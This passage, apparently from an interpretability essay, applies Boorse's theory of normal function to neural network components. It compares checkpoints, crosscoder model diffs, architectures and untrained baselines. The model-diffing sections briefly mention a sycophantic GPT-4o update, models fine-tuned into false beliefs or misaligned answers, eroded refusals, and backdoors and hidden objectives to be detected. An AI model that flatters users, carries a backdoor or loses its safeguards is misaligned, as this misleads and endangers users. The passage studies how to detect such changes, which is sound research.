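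A neuron with the same index in two checkpoints may not have the same function, though. Biderman and colleagues describe a study by Tigges and co-authors that followed circuits across checkpoints. The high-level mechanisms stayed consistent, but the neurons involved changed considerably. If neuron 347 stops activating, another neuron may now perform its function.

Comparing a component with its counterparts in earlier checkpoints of the same run shows how it developed. Comparison with the base model shows what fine-tuning changed, and comparison with other models fine-tuned from the same base shows whether their fine-tuning had the same effect.

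### Training step as age

Each of Boorse's reference classes covers a single age group. For a network, the training step (the number of weight updates so far) could stand in for age, since doing little at step 10 doesn't make an attention head faulty.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied this development in a language model with 16 attention heads and about 3 million weights, using four seeds. They nudged each head's weights and checked whether the changes that hurt the model overall also made a particular next token less likely. If so, the head probably helps predict that token.

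Hoogland and co-authors had already divided the training of this model into five stages. The model learns which tokens commonly follow each other in the first stage, which ends around step 900, and learns longer patterns in the second. Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form in the third stage, which ends around step 9,000. Induction heads begin to form in the fourth, which ends around step 17,500. These heads continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the".

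The measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this timetable. A direction that separates repeated sequences from other text explained 2.3% of the variation among repeated sequences at step 9,000 and 6.4% at step 17,500. A weak induction head is therefore normal at step 9,000 but might indicate a problem at step 17,500.

The evidence that these stages are natural is mixed. All four seeds developed a very similar overall organization, although they used different heads. Two seeds ended with two induction heads, and the other two ended with only one. The stage boundaries also shifted slightly between seeds. The model's responses to spaces and line breaks split off from its other responses partway through training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4, so neither path looks abnormal.

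The boundaries also depend on what the researcher measures. The usual score for induction heads changes mostly in the fourth stage, while their connection to previous-token heads strengthens gradually from about step 2,000. The fifth stage covers about 65% of training, but Hoogland and co-authors did not identify its main development. Biderman and colleagues also describe work by Kangaslahti and co-authors, who found that a smooth overall loss can hide sudden breakthroughs in particular skills. Each skill may therefore need its own timetable, whereas Boorse assigns a whole organism to one age group.

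Comparing runs at the same training step can produce false alarms, because runs can reach the same stage of development at different steps. Suppose that at step 12,000 the induction heads of other runs average 0.60 on some measure, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the head under study has reached only 0.36. Its z-score is −3. If its run is late, and other runs averaged 0.38 at the same stage with a similar standard deviation, its z-score against them is about −0.3. But a fault could have caused the delay, as it can with late puberty.

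Boorse was uncertain whether old age is a proper stage of life, and late training raises a closely similar question for networks. According to Biderman and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorize it in their weights. An induction head that weakens late in training might therefore be deteriorating, or the model might no longer need it.

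Some parts have the opposite problem and persist too long. Biderman and colleagues report that neurons which activate for only one class of output, which researchers once hoped would make networks easy to understand, turned out to harm performance. They also report that Ranadive and co-authors found these neurons to be left over from early training. Such a neuron would look normal compared with early checkpoints.

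An age class consists of other networks at the same stage, so it doesn't solve the problem of a model trained only once. The model's own earlier checkpoints, like a patient's childhood records, can show that a part has changed, but not whether other networks change in the same way.

### How much changes between checkpoints

Nandan and colleagues also measured whether universal neurons keep their counterparts in other runs as training continues, checking the five Stanford runs at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers. Middle layers were less stable. Universal neurons are so rare that chance alone would produce far less persistence.

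Persistence was slightly lower between steps 100,000 and 300,000 than over the shorter intervals, which Nandan and colleagues attribute to gradual drift. But if each interval had removed a random 15% of the remaining neurons, only about 72% would have been left after two intervals. The slight drop suggests that many of the lost neurons were near the cut-off, where they can cross in either direction.

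The measure also misses a change in function if a neuron and its counterpart in another run both start responding to the same new thing, because the neuron remains universal. High persistence makes earlier checkpoints a plausible reference class, but a researcher still has to compare what the neuron responds to across checkpoints.

### Comparing the features of two models

Model diffing compares the internal features of two models, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. It focuses on what changed, which should be easier to understand than a whole model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that it could have caught, before release, the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering.

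Training a separate SAE on each model would create spurious differences, because latents vary with the SAE's random seed. In 2024, Lindsey and co-authors introduced the crosscoder, an SAE trained jointly on both models. Each latent has one activation per input, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct that model's activations. If the base model's direction has a norm near zero, the latent seems to belong only to the fine-tuned model.

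Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this measure of the difference:

D = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the longer of the two)

A latent scores 0.5 if its chat and base directions have equal lengths, and 0.975 if the chat direction has length 2.0 and the base direction 0.1. Latents that score from 0.9 to 1 are labeled "chat-only", and those from 0.4 to 0.6 "shared".

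Minder and colleagues applied a standard crosscoder to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and got 3,176 chat-only latents. Most of these were not actually specific to the chat model. The crosscoder's training penalizes long directions, which can shrink a latent's base direction to zero even when the base model still uses the feature, though weakly. The crosscoder can also represent one feature with two latents, one for each model, at no extra penalty. They found 109 such pairs, with nearly identical directions.

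To detect these false differences, they measured how well each chat-only latent explained the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents and doesn't penalize length directly. Most of its chat-only latents passed the check. Many had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false, and 40% responded mainly to the markers that structure a conversation.

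An intervention supported the new crosscoder's ranking. Minder and colleagues ran the base model's activations through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's when they added chat latents to those activations. They used the 3,176 latents with the highest D. Over the first nine tokens they measured, adding the top half of these closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. For the standard crosscoder, a higher D didn't identify the more important latents.

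The inputs can create false differences too, because fine-tuning changes the data as well as the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy by Bricken and co-authors, who start with an SAE trained on the base model. They train it further on the base model with the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with the base data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Only features that appear solely in the final combination are likely to come from fine-tuning. This method varies the rows (networks) and columns (inputs) of the grid separately.

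### Differences that a crosscoder misses

A crosscoder corrected for false differences can still miss real ones. Minder and colleagues point out that their improved version favors shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so the crosscoder favors it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. As a result, the crosscoder can leave out a rare but important change.

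Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including some that gave risky financial advice and one that had learned a false belief about baking. The Delta-Crosscoder reserves most of its latents for differences and trains them to predict how the activations of the original and fine-tuned models differ. It found latents that influenced the new behavior in all ten models, while two older designs did so in six and four.

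Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a measure where 0.5 means equal use by both models, all the latents reserved for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506. The method therefore doesn't produce large false differences between identical networks. But this comparison doesn't measure how much harmless fine-tuning runs differ from one another, and an anomaly score needs that spread. Fine-tuning one base model several times on harmless data, with different seeds, would provide it.

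Even a real difference may not be a new component. When Kassem and colleagues asked the base model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, it correctly disagreed, but it agreed after they added to its activations the direction they had found. The base model could already respond to that direction, so fine-tuning may only have made the direction active more often. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoders can't separate new latents from old ones whose activity has shifted.

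Simpler methods can work about as well for finding changes in behavior. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences, and an improved version of this method performed comparably to an SAE-based one. *Diff Mining* (2026) detects hidden fine-tuning objectives by comparing two models' scores for possible next tokens. These methods don't identify the component responsible, so a researcher who wants an anomaly score for a component still needs to examine the model's internals.

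### The base model or the siblings

Developers fine-tune a model to change it, so a difference from the base model isn't by itself a defect. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) gives an example from six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It reads off a prediction at each layer and measures how far that is from the model's final prediction. In all six pairs, the tuned model's predictions converged on its final one at later layers than the base model's did. This delay remained after allowing for differences in confidence.

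Suppose an instruction-tuned model has a late gap of 0.50. Suppose also that base models average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and other instruction-tuned models average 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The model then scores +4 against base models, but only about +0.3 against other instruction-tuned models. The first score resembles a T-score and the second a Z-score. The Z-score is more useful here because settling late seems to be an ordinary effect of instruction tuning.

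When fine-tuning commonly does harm, comparing a model with its siblings can hide the damage. Biderman and colleagues note that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Suppose a component that supports refusals contributes 0.60 in a safety-trained model and 0.30 after further fine-tuning on recipes. If siblings fine-tuned on travel guides and sports reports average 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the component is only 0.5 standard deviations below their average. It looks normal because the siblings have lost the same protection, just as a woman of 80 who has lost bone can look normal compared with other women her age.

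Some changes are side effects that the developers neither wanted nor expected. One explanation, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), is that strengthening a feature also strengthens others that overlap with it. In one test, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure code. When they removed the half of the data closest to toxic features, the number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57. They did not specify how many answers they sampled, so the rate is unknown. Still, the result suggests judging a change by whether it serves the purpose of the fine-tuning.

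A comparison with one base model also provides no standard deviation. Siblings fine-tuned from the same base can supply one fairly cheaply. If a fine-tuning run costs $100,000, the 19 siblings needed for a one-sided rank test at the 5% level cost $1.9 million. They have to use the same fine-tuning data and differ only in seed, since training for other tasks would introduce other differences. The test can then show whether this fine-tuning run was unusual, but not whether the base model was.

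### Many checkpoints from one run

A hundred saved checkpoints are not a hundred independent samples, because each one starts from the weights of the last. Suppose that a component's values at neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.95, which fades steadily with distance. The effective number of independent values for estimating the mean is then

100 × (1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6

Saving checkpoints more often would raise the correlation between successive checkpoints and add little information. Even a perfect record of one run couldn't show how much networks trained from different seeds vary.

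Neighboring checkpoints also make the spread look too small. Suppose a head scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51 at five successive checkpoints, then 0.54 at the next. Its z-score against those five values is +3.8. If matching heads in other runs average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its z-score against them is only +0.6. The new value is therefore ordinary for the training recipe, even though the head changed unusually fast for this run.

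Slow drift causes the opposite error. Suppose a component moves 0.5 standard deviations in the same direction at each checkpoint, with the standard deviation taken from other runs. It passes every comparison with the previous checkpoint, but after twenty steps it is 10 standard deviations from where it started. If the direction of each step were random, the typical distance would be only about 2.2 standard deviations.

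Using several recent checkpoints doesn't help. If d is the size of each step, the mean of the previous five values is 3d behind the current one, and their standard deviation is about 1.58d. The anomaly score is

z = 3d / 1.58d ≈ 1.9

The step size cancels out, so a perfectly steady drift scores below the usual cut-off of 2 at any speed. Noise would push an occasional score above 2, but those scores would look like ordinary false alarms.

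Comparing a component with a fixed early checkpoint reveals gradual drift, but it also flags everything the network has properly learned since. An engineer could compare against the previous checkpoint to find sudden faults and against the fixed one to find accumulated change. If the accumulated change is large, the engineer then needs to test whether the component still does its job.

### Faults from a shared ancestor

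Comparing related checkpoints cannot reveal a fault that they all inherited. Suppose corrupted pretraining data leaves a base model with a weak head for recognizing dates, which contributes 0.20 to the correct answer. The head contributes 0.21 in one fine-tuned version and averages 0.22 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.02. It is therefore only 0.5 standard deviations below their mean, and a crosscoder would probably show its features as shared. If comparable heads in models trained on clean data average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the same head is about 4.9 standard deviations below the mean.

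There is some evidence that faults pass down in this way. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Ghate and co-authors suggesting that bias introduced in pretraining persists through fine-tuning. A bias that the siblings share would look normal when they are compared with each other, and adding more siblings would only make the result look more certain.

Earlier checkpoints can help if the fault entered partway through pretraining. If corrupted documents first appear at step 60,000, for example, a checkpoint from step 50,000 predates the damage. By testing later checkpoints, a researcher could find roughly when the head began to fail and which data the network was training on then. But if the corruption was present from the first step, every checkpoint is affected, and the comparison has to include networks trained on different data.

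## Other architectures and untrained networks as the class

Networks of other designs make up the widest reference class, and they can show whether a component is unusual for its task or only for its training recipe. If networks with different layouts all develop the same way of working out who "she" refers to in a story, the task probably favors that solution, and a network without it is unusual among all networks that perform the task. If only one recipe produces the solution, a network trained with another recipe may perform the task well without it.

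Different architectures usually come from different developers, who prepare their own data, so this class can also expose some faults that related checkpoints share. It can't expose all of them, because developers draw on much of the same web text, and a pattern that appears in every architecture may come from that text rather than from the task.

### What can still be matched

GPT-2, Pythia and most current language models are transformers, which rely on attention heads. Mamba is a state-space model and has no attention heads. It processes text in order and compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. No part of Mamba corresponds to a particular attention head in GPT-2, so researchers have to compare the two models at a more abstract level.

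Researchers can compare networks by the roles their components play. Makou and colleagues mention successor heads, which continue a series such as Monday, Tuesday. Gould and co-authors found these heads in several families of models. Researchers can also compare features by checking whether a latent from one network is active on the same text as a latent from the other. The most abstract option is to compare geometry, the pattern of distances between a network's representations of a set of inputs. Researchers can use this even to compare a vision model with a language model, but geometry describes a whole layer, so an unusual result doesn't identify the component responsible.

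### Features in transformers and state-space models

*Towards Universality* (2024) compared SAE latents from a transformer and from Mamba, and found that most features were quite similar. Both networks also used the same algorithm to continue repeated sequences, apart from a difference the paper calls "Off-by-One". The paper did not measure how similar the two circuits were, and it warns that features the SAEs missed may differ more.

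*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) compares latents in a small Mamba and Pythia 70M on 10 million tokens. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If each latent is active on 100 tokens and they share 80, the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Nagaraj reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features clustered toward the upper end of the distribution, and calls this preliminary support for universality.

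That figure is hard to accept as it stands, because Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same transformer, Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. A transformer's features can hardly match Mamba's better than they match its own, so the two studies must have used very different standards for a match.

A similarity score between two architectures needs a baseline score between two seeds of one architecture. If matched features have an average similarity of 0.70 between two transformers with different seeds and 0.66 between a transformer and Mamba, changing the architecture lowers the similarity by only 0.04, and the rest of the mismatch comes from the seeds and the SAEs. *Towards Universality* proposes a measure of this kind to estimate the effect of architecture alone.

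Nagaraj did find one difference. Pythia had separate features for different formatting oddities, while Mamba combined unrelated ones in what Nagaraj calls "junk drawer" neurons, supposedly to save memory. Such a neuron would look defective next to a transformer's. If the explanation is right, these neurons are an ordinary consequence of a small memory, and we can tell whether a particular Mamba has too many only by comparing it with other state-space models.

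### Crosscoders between different designs

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Because ordinary crosscoders are biased toward shared latents, the paper introduces a version that reserves some latents for each model alone. The experimenters set the reserved share at 5% of 131,072 latents in the main experiments, so that share doesn't measure how much the two models differ.

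The researchers tested the shared latents on a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They used the latents to translate this direction into Qwen's activations, and adding the translated direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. At least some high-level features therefore correspond across the two architectures.

One reserved latent in Qwen controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Neither had much effect when transferred to the other model. The first appeared in all three crosscoders trained with different seeds, and the second appeared in two. But most of the reserved latents captured no meaningful difference in behavior.

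These political differences probably come more from the training data than from the architecture, though the paper makes no claim about their origin. Comparing two companies' models varies the data, the training method and the architecture at once. A second comparison found a similar Chinese latent in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, so it is not an independent case.

### Geometry and the baseline for chance

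Measures of agreement between networks need a baseline, because even unrelated networks agree somewhat by chance. One such measure, neighbor overlap, takes the k inputs most similar to a given input in each network and computes the fraction that the two lists share. With m inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(m − 1).

Shi and colleagues measured this overlap between vision and language models with k = 10. When they enlarged the set from 256 captioned images to 16,384, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the ratio of median overlap to chance rose from about 2 to about 14. The networks therefore seem to agree more on the larger set once the researcher allows for chance, even though the raw overlap is lower.

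The baseline for another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), also depends on the networks. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and compares all the distances between inputs, not just the nearest neighbors. Its baseline rises with the number of dimensions the representations effectively use. For 1,024 inputs, the CKA expected by chance is about 0.05 if both networks use 50 dimensions and about 0.20 if both use 200.

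If larger models use more dimensions, correcting for chance can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In Meta's LLaMA-1 family, Shi and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's size and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. Both numbers are rough because the test included only three model sizes. The trend reversed when they took the best score over all pairs of layers, but kept its sign when they used layers at a fixed depth.

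Shi and colleagues suggest that the same problem may affect the universal-neuron score, which is a neuron's best correlation with real neurons minus its best correlation with random mixtures. A larger network supplies more mixtures, so the best one tends to correlate more strongly. For example, a neuron in a small network might have a best correlation of 0.70 with real neurons and 0.15 with mixtures. Its score is 0.55, and it counts as universal. If a neuron in a large network has correlations of 0.74 and 0.28, its score is 0.46 and it does not count as universal, although it matches a real neuron more closely. The share of universal neurons can therefore fall as networks grow, even if the neurons match as well as before.

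Shi and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but did not test it. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues found about as low a share of universal neurons in Pythia 160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small, as in GPT-2 medium. They also found more redundancy in the weights of GPT-2 small, which may make it the exception. Repeating the count with one baseline for all sizes, as Shi and colleagues propose, would show how much of the gap comes from the subtraction.

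Even when agreement between vision models is measured reliably, a model that differs from the others is not much more likely to be a bad one. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored 162 vision models by how universal their representations were. For the 101 models with a reported accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the correlation between universality and accuracy was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation between their rankings was about zero.

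### The clock and the pizza

Neural networks can solve even a trivial task in more than one way. One example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock). Nanda and co-authors found small transformers that place each number on a circle and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) later named this the clock algorithm and showed that similar networks sometimes use a different one, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle.

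*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out how each algorithm scores a candidate answer c to the sum a + b:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The constant k sets the size of each step around the circle. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score also depends on the distance between a and b. On a 12-hour clock with steps of 30 degrees, the right answer to 8 + 6 scores 1 with the clock algorithm and 0.87 with the pizza algorithm.

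The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the center. If the numbers wrap around at 59, two numbers 29 apart score only about 0.03 at the smallest k. They score almost 1 at twice that k, so using several circles at once can make up for this weakness. Zhong and co-authors often found several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm running in parallel.

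They also found that networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other as network width and attention strength varied. This counts against the main argument for the widest class, because the task doesn't determine the solution if such small design changes alter the algorithm for adding two numbers.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the clock and pizza algorithms both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Since 59 is prime, a network can only approximate this. In both kinds of network, groups of neurons respond to numbers at different spacings, and each group narrows down the answer further. In one pizza network, a group responded to numbers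 about 4 apart.

A pizza network is therefore unusual among clock networks if the researcher compares formulas, but ordinary if they compare the use of remainders. Makou and colleagues similarly warn that circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. But a researcher can't choose whatever level of description makes the networks agree, because at a coarse enough level every network that gets the sums right "does addition". The level has to be fine enough that a network could get the sums right and still fail to match.

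### Untrained networks

Untrained networks are a strange reference class because none of them can perform the task. Researchers use them as a null, a comparison that shows what a measurement looks like without its supposed cause. If a pattern also appears in networks with random weights, training isn't needed to explain it.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the latent, then used the explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a new text. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input tokens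 with random noise, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test at least does not always give high scores.

Latents in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured the range with entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight.

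Suppose a latent in a trained network has an explanation score of 0.85 and an entropy of 3 bits. If latents in random networks have a mean explanation score of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.04, this latent's anomaly score for explanation is +0.5. If their mean entropy is 0.8 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5, its anomaly score for entropy is +4.4. In this example, only the entropy is evidence that training shaped the latent.

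Random networks may get high explanation scores because language already has the kind of structure that SAEs detect. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network can preserve the information that it occurred. The result may not hold for every model or type of input. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest Pythia, and Karvonen and co-authors found that SAEs did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones when the inputs were chess games. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average explanation score isn't enough to prove that SAEs have found something training produced.

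The researcher also has to decide what to randomize. Heap and colleagues used the weights from before the first training step, and separately drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The second kind of network resembled the trained model more closely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the network unchanged and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the network's behavior, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Both papers recommend such baselines for future work on SAEs.

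Untrained baselines can mislead too. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared image networks with brain scans from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The untrained network matched the scans better, with a correlation of 0.053 against 0.022 for the trained network. Yet the trained network recognized 75% of images, while the untrained one recognized only 10%, which is chance. The untrained network's advantage vanished when the test images had the same resolution as the training images, and it reversed when a later analysis standardized the units. Even a single brightness value for each image matched the scans as well as the untrained network did.

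### Structure without normal function

A component that is very unlike anything in an untrained network got its structure from training, but it may still work badly. The head for recognizing dates, for example, contributes 0.60 in a healthy model and 0.20 after training on corrupted data. If heads in untrained networks average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the healthy head scores +30 and the damaged one +10. Both are far outside the class, and a backdoor deliberately trained into the model would be too.

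A component can also resemble those in untrained networks and still be useful. Heap and colleagues cite work by Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the part of a transformer that turns tokens into numbers and left the other weights random. The networks still learned surprising algorithmic skills, and their random components contributed to those skills despite being typical of untrained networks.

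Untrained networks are a good reference class for checking whether training produced a component, but a bad one for checking whether the component works normally, because faulty trained components can also differ from untrained ones.

### All animal hearts

Comparing a network with every other design has the opposite weakness. It can make an abnormal component look normal, as comparing a human heart with all animal hearts would. Suppose a man's heart beats 150 times a minute at rest. If men have a mean resting rate of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, his z-score is +8. Against a collection of animals from whales to shrews, with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 200, it is −0.5. Similarly, some babies are born with only one working ventricle and need surgery, but a single ventricle is not unusual among all animals, since every frog has one.

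Boorse would reject this class because its members don't share a design, and he would be right when the class is used to judge how much a component contributes. If a transformer's head contributes 0.20 where other runs of its recipe average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, its z-score is −5. Against parts with the same role in many architectures, which might average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z-score is only −1. A researcher could make the head look normal by adding architectures until the spread was wide enough.

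Some failures are still abnormal in the widest class. A heart that moves no blood is abnormal for any animal that has a heart. Researchers can therefore use the widest class to help determine what a part is for, and a narrower class to determine how much of that function is enough. This works only if they compare roles rather than parts. If they compared parts, a transformer with no induction heads would seem normal, because Mamba has no attention heads. But if networks of every design can continue a repeated sequence and this transformer can't, its failure is unusual even in the widest class.

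## Classes that contain several designs or a hidden fault

A narrow reference class, such as the runs of one training recipe, is a useful standard only if its members work in roughly the same way and most of them work well. Some classes contain two groups of networks that work differently, and others contain a fault that nobody has noticed. Boorse's theory requires that researchers be able to divide such a class into groups, or remove its faulty members, without already knowing which members are faulty. Kingma's objections suggest that researchers can't do this.

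### Half the runs at 0 and half at 1

Suppose half the runs of a recipe score 0 on some measure and the other half score 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every run is one standard deviation from the mean and none looks unusual. A broken run that scores 0.5 has an anomaly score of 0, so it looks typical even though no other run scores close to it.

Uneven groups cause a different error. If a share p of the runs scores 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The anomaly score of a run at 0 is then

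z = −√(p / (1 − p))

This gives −1 when p is 0.5, −2 when it is 0.8 and −3 when it is 0.9. The usual cut-off therefore flags the runs at 0 when they make up less than a fifth of the class, whether or not anything is wrong with them. When p is 0.9, a broken run at 0.5 scores only −1.3 and is not flagged.

Dividing the class into its two groups makes the run at 0.5 stand out. If the groups average 0.03 and 0.97, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, the run is more than 15 standard deviations from both averages. An algorithm can find the groups without any information about faults, because it only has to look for a gap in the values.

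After the class is divided, every run in the lower group looks normal, just as heavy drinkers would if they were compared only with each other. This is the right result if the lower group is a second design, as male and female are two designs within a species. But if the lower group has a defect, dividing the class hides it.

### Runs that learn different rules

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a close match to this example in small language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. To make a question from "the unicorn that can fly does move", an English speaker moves "does" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, which here is "can". The questions in the training data fit both rules, so it takes a separate test to show which one a model learned. Models score 100%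 on that test if they follow the grammatical rule and 0% if they follow the crude one.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds for each setting. With six-layer networks and data that mostly favored the grammatical rule, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. A score in between means the run applies the rules inconsistently, like the broken run at 0.5. With three-layer networks, the scores clustered around 70%, apparently because these networks were too small to learn either rule properly. A score of 70% is therefore typical for a three-layer network but unusual for a six-layer one.

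The same study also found two groups among 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues reset each copy's last attention layer and output layer to different random values, then trained the copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some copies stayed near 0% accuracy because they had not learned the answer format. The others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The copies shared most of their starting weights, so this is weaker evidence about models trained independently from scratch.

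The split also appeared in the loss on the test questions, so it wasn't just an effect of marking answers right or wrong. But the loss on the training text formed one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a researcher who checked only that loss would have had no reason to divide the class.

### Separate basins

Researchers had already found such groups among fine-tuned models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 copies of BERT that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

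They compared the copies by mixing the weights of two models in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. If the loss rises between the two models, a barrier separates them and they lie in different basins. The copies formed two clusters, with 12 models in the smaller one.

On ordinary test sentences, the smaller cluster averaged 83.9% accuracy and the larger one 84.4%. On sentence pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat", the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% and the larger one 30.1%. The models in the smaller cluster seem to ignore word order.

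An anomaly score would probably not have flagged the models in the smaller cluster. The published figures imply that all 100 models average about 27.6% on these pairs, with a standard deviation of about 12.3 points. A typical member of the smaller cluster therefore scores about −1.5, and still only −1.9 when compared with the larger cluster alone.

A small sample could easily have missed the smaller cluster. If 12% of runs belong to it, a sample of five runs will miss it 53% of the time, and a sample of 19 will miss it 9% of the time. Several of the GPT-2 studies used the same five runs, so they could all have missed a less common design.

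The smaller cluster can be the better one. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 48 models to recognize ungrammatical sentences, and one model fell outside the main basin. On examples from unfamiliar sources it scored 0.576, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the others averaged 0.537 with a standard deviation of 0.015. Its anomaly score was +2.6, so removing outliers to clean the class would have removed the model that generalized best.

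More training might have merged some clusters, but probably not all. On a third task, recognizing duplicate questions, models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted toward the larger one as fine-tuning continued, while those near the smaller cluster's center became more firmly settled there. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters on the sentence-pair task. Whether a class of fine-tuned models needs dividing may therefore depend on the base model.

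These clusters matter for components too, because Biderman and colleagues cite work by Li and co-authors that links such groups to different internal mechanisms. A difference in circuit structure isn't enough to establish a second design, though. When Makou and colleagues repeated their word-frequency study on subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure, but their connections were useful across all the frequency bands.

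### Rules that training cannot separate

English grammar determines which rule is right in the question task, but some training tasks give no reason to favor one rule over another. Liao and Liang (2026) built such a task from short artificial documents in *Shortcut Before Circuit*. Each document states an item's value several times and later replaces it with a new value, which appears once, and the network has to give the current value. In every training document, the most recent value is also the rarest, so a network can succeed by following either cue.

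To separate the cues, they edited test documents to make the old value the rare one while keeping the new value correct. They measured the share of documents in which this edit increased the network's preference for the old value. A share near 1 suggests that the network favors rare values, and a share near 0 that it favors repeated ones. If repetition makes no consistent difference, the share should be about 0.5.

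Liao and Liang trained three seeds in each of 25 settings. All 75 runs were at least 99.9% accurate, but in 13 settings the three shares differed by more than 0.3. In the most extreme setting they were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, with a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.441. Since a share must be between 0 and 1, a fourth run could be at most 1.2 standard deviations below the mean or 1.1 above it, so no result could count as anomalous.

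Three seeds are too few to show whether the runs form clusters or are spread evenly. The middle run may be ignoring how often a value appears, as a network that looks for the latest value should. It therefore isn't necessarily broken, whereas a middling run in the question task would be.

Training longer might reduce the spread, but Liao and Liang say they can't tell by how much. One run went from 0.34 at step 10,000 to 0.86 at step 12,000 while its accuracy stayed at 100%. If a network can move from one group to another during training without a change in accuracy, the groups are a weak basis for separate reference classes.

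### A second design or a defect

We can't tell from a cluster's size whether it is a defect, since the single outlier among the 48 grammar models was the best of them. Boorse's test of coherence isn't enough either, because a network that always moves the first auxiliary verb is coherent. Wiśniewski's criterion also fails, at least for Liao and Liang's documents, because both cues always give the right answer there, so neither raises the training loss.

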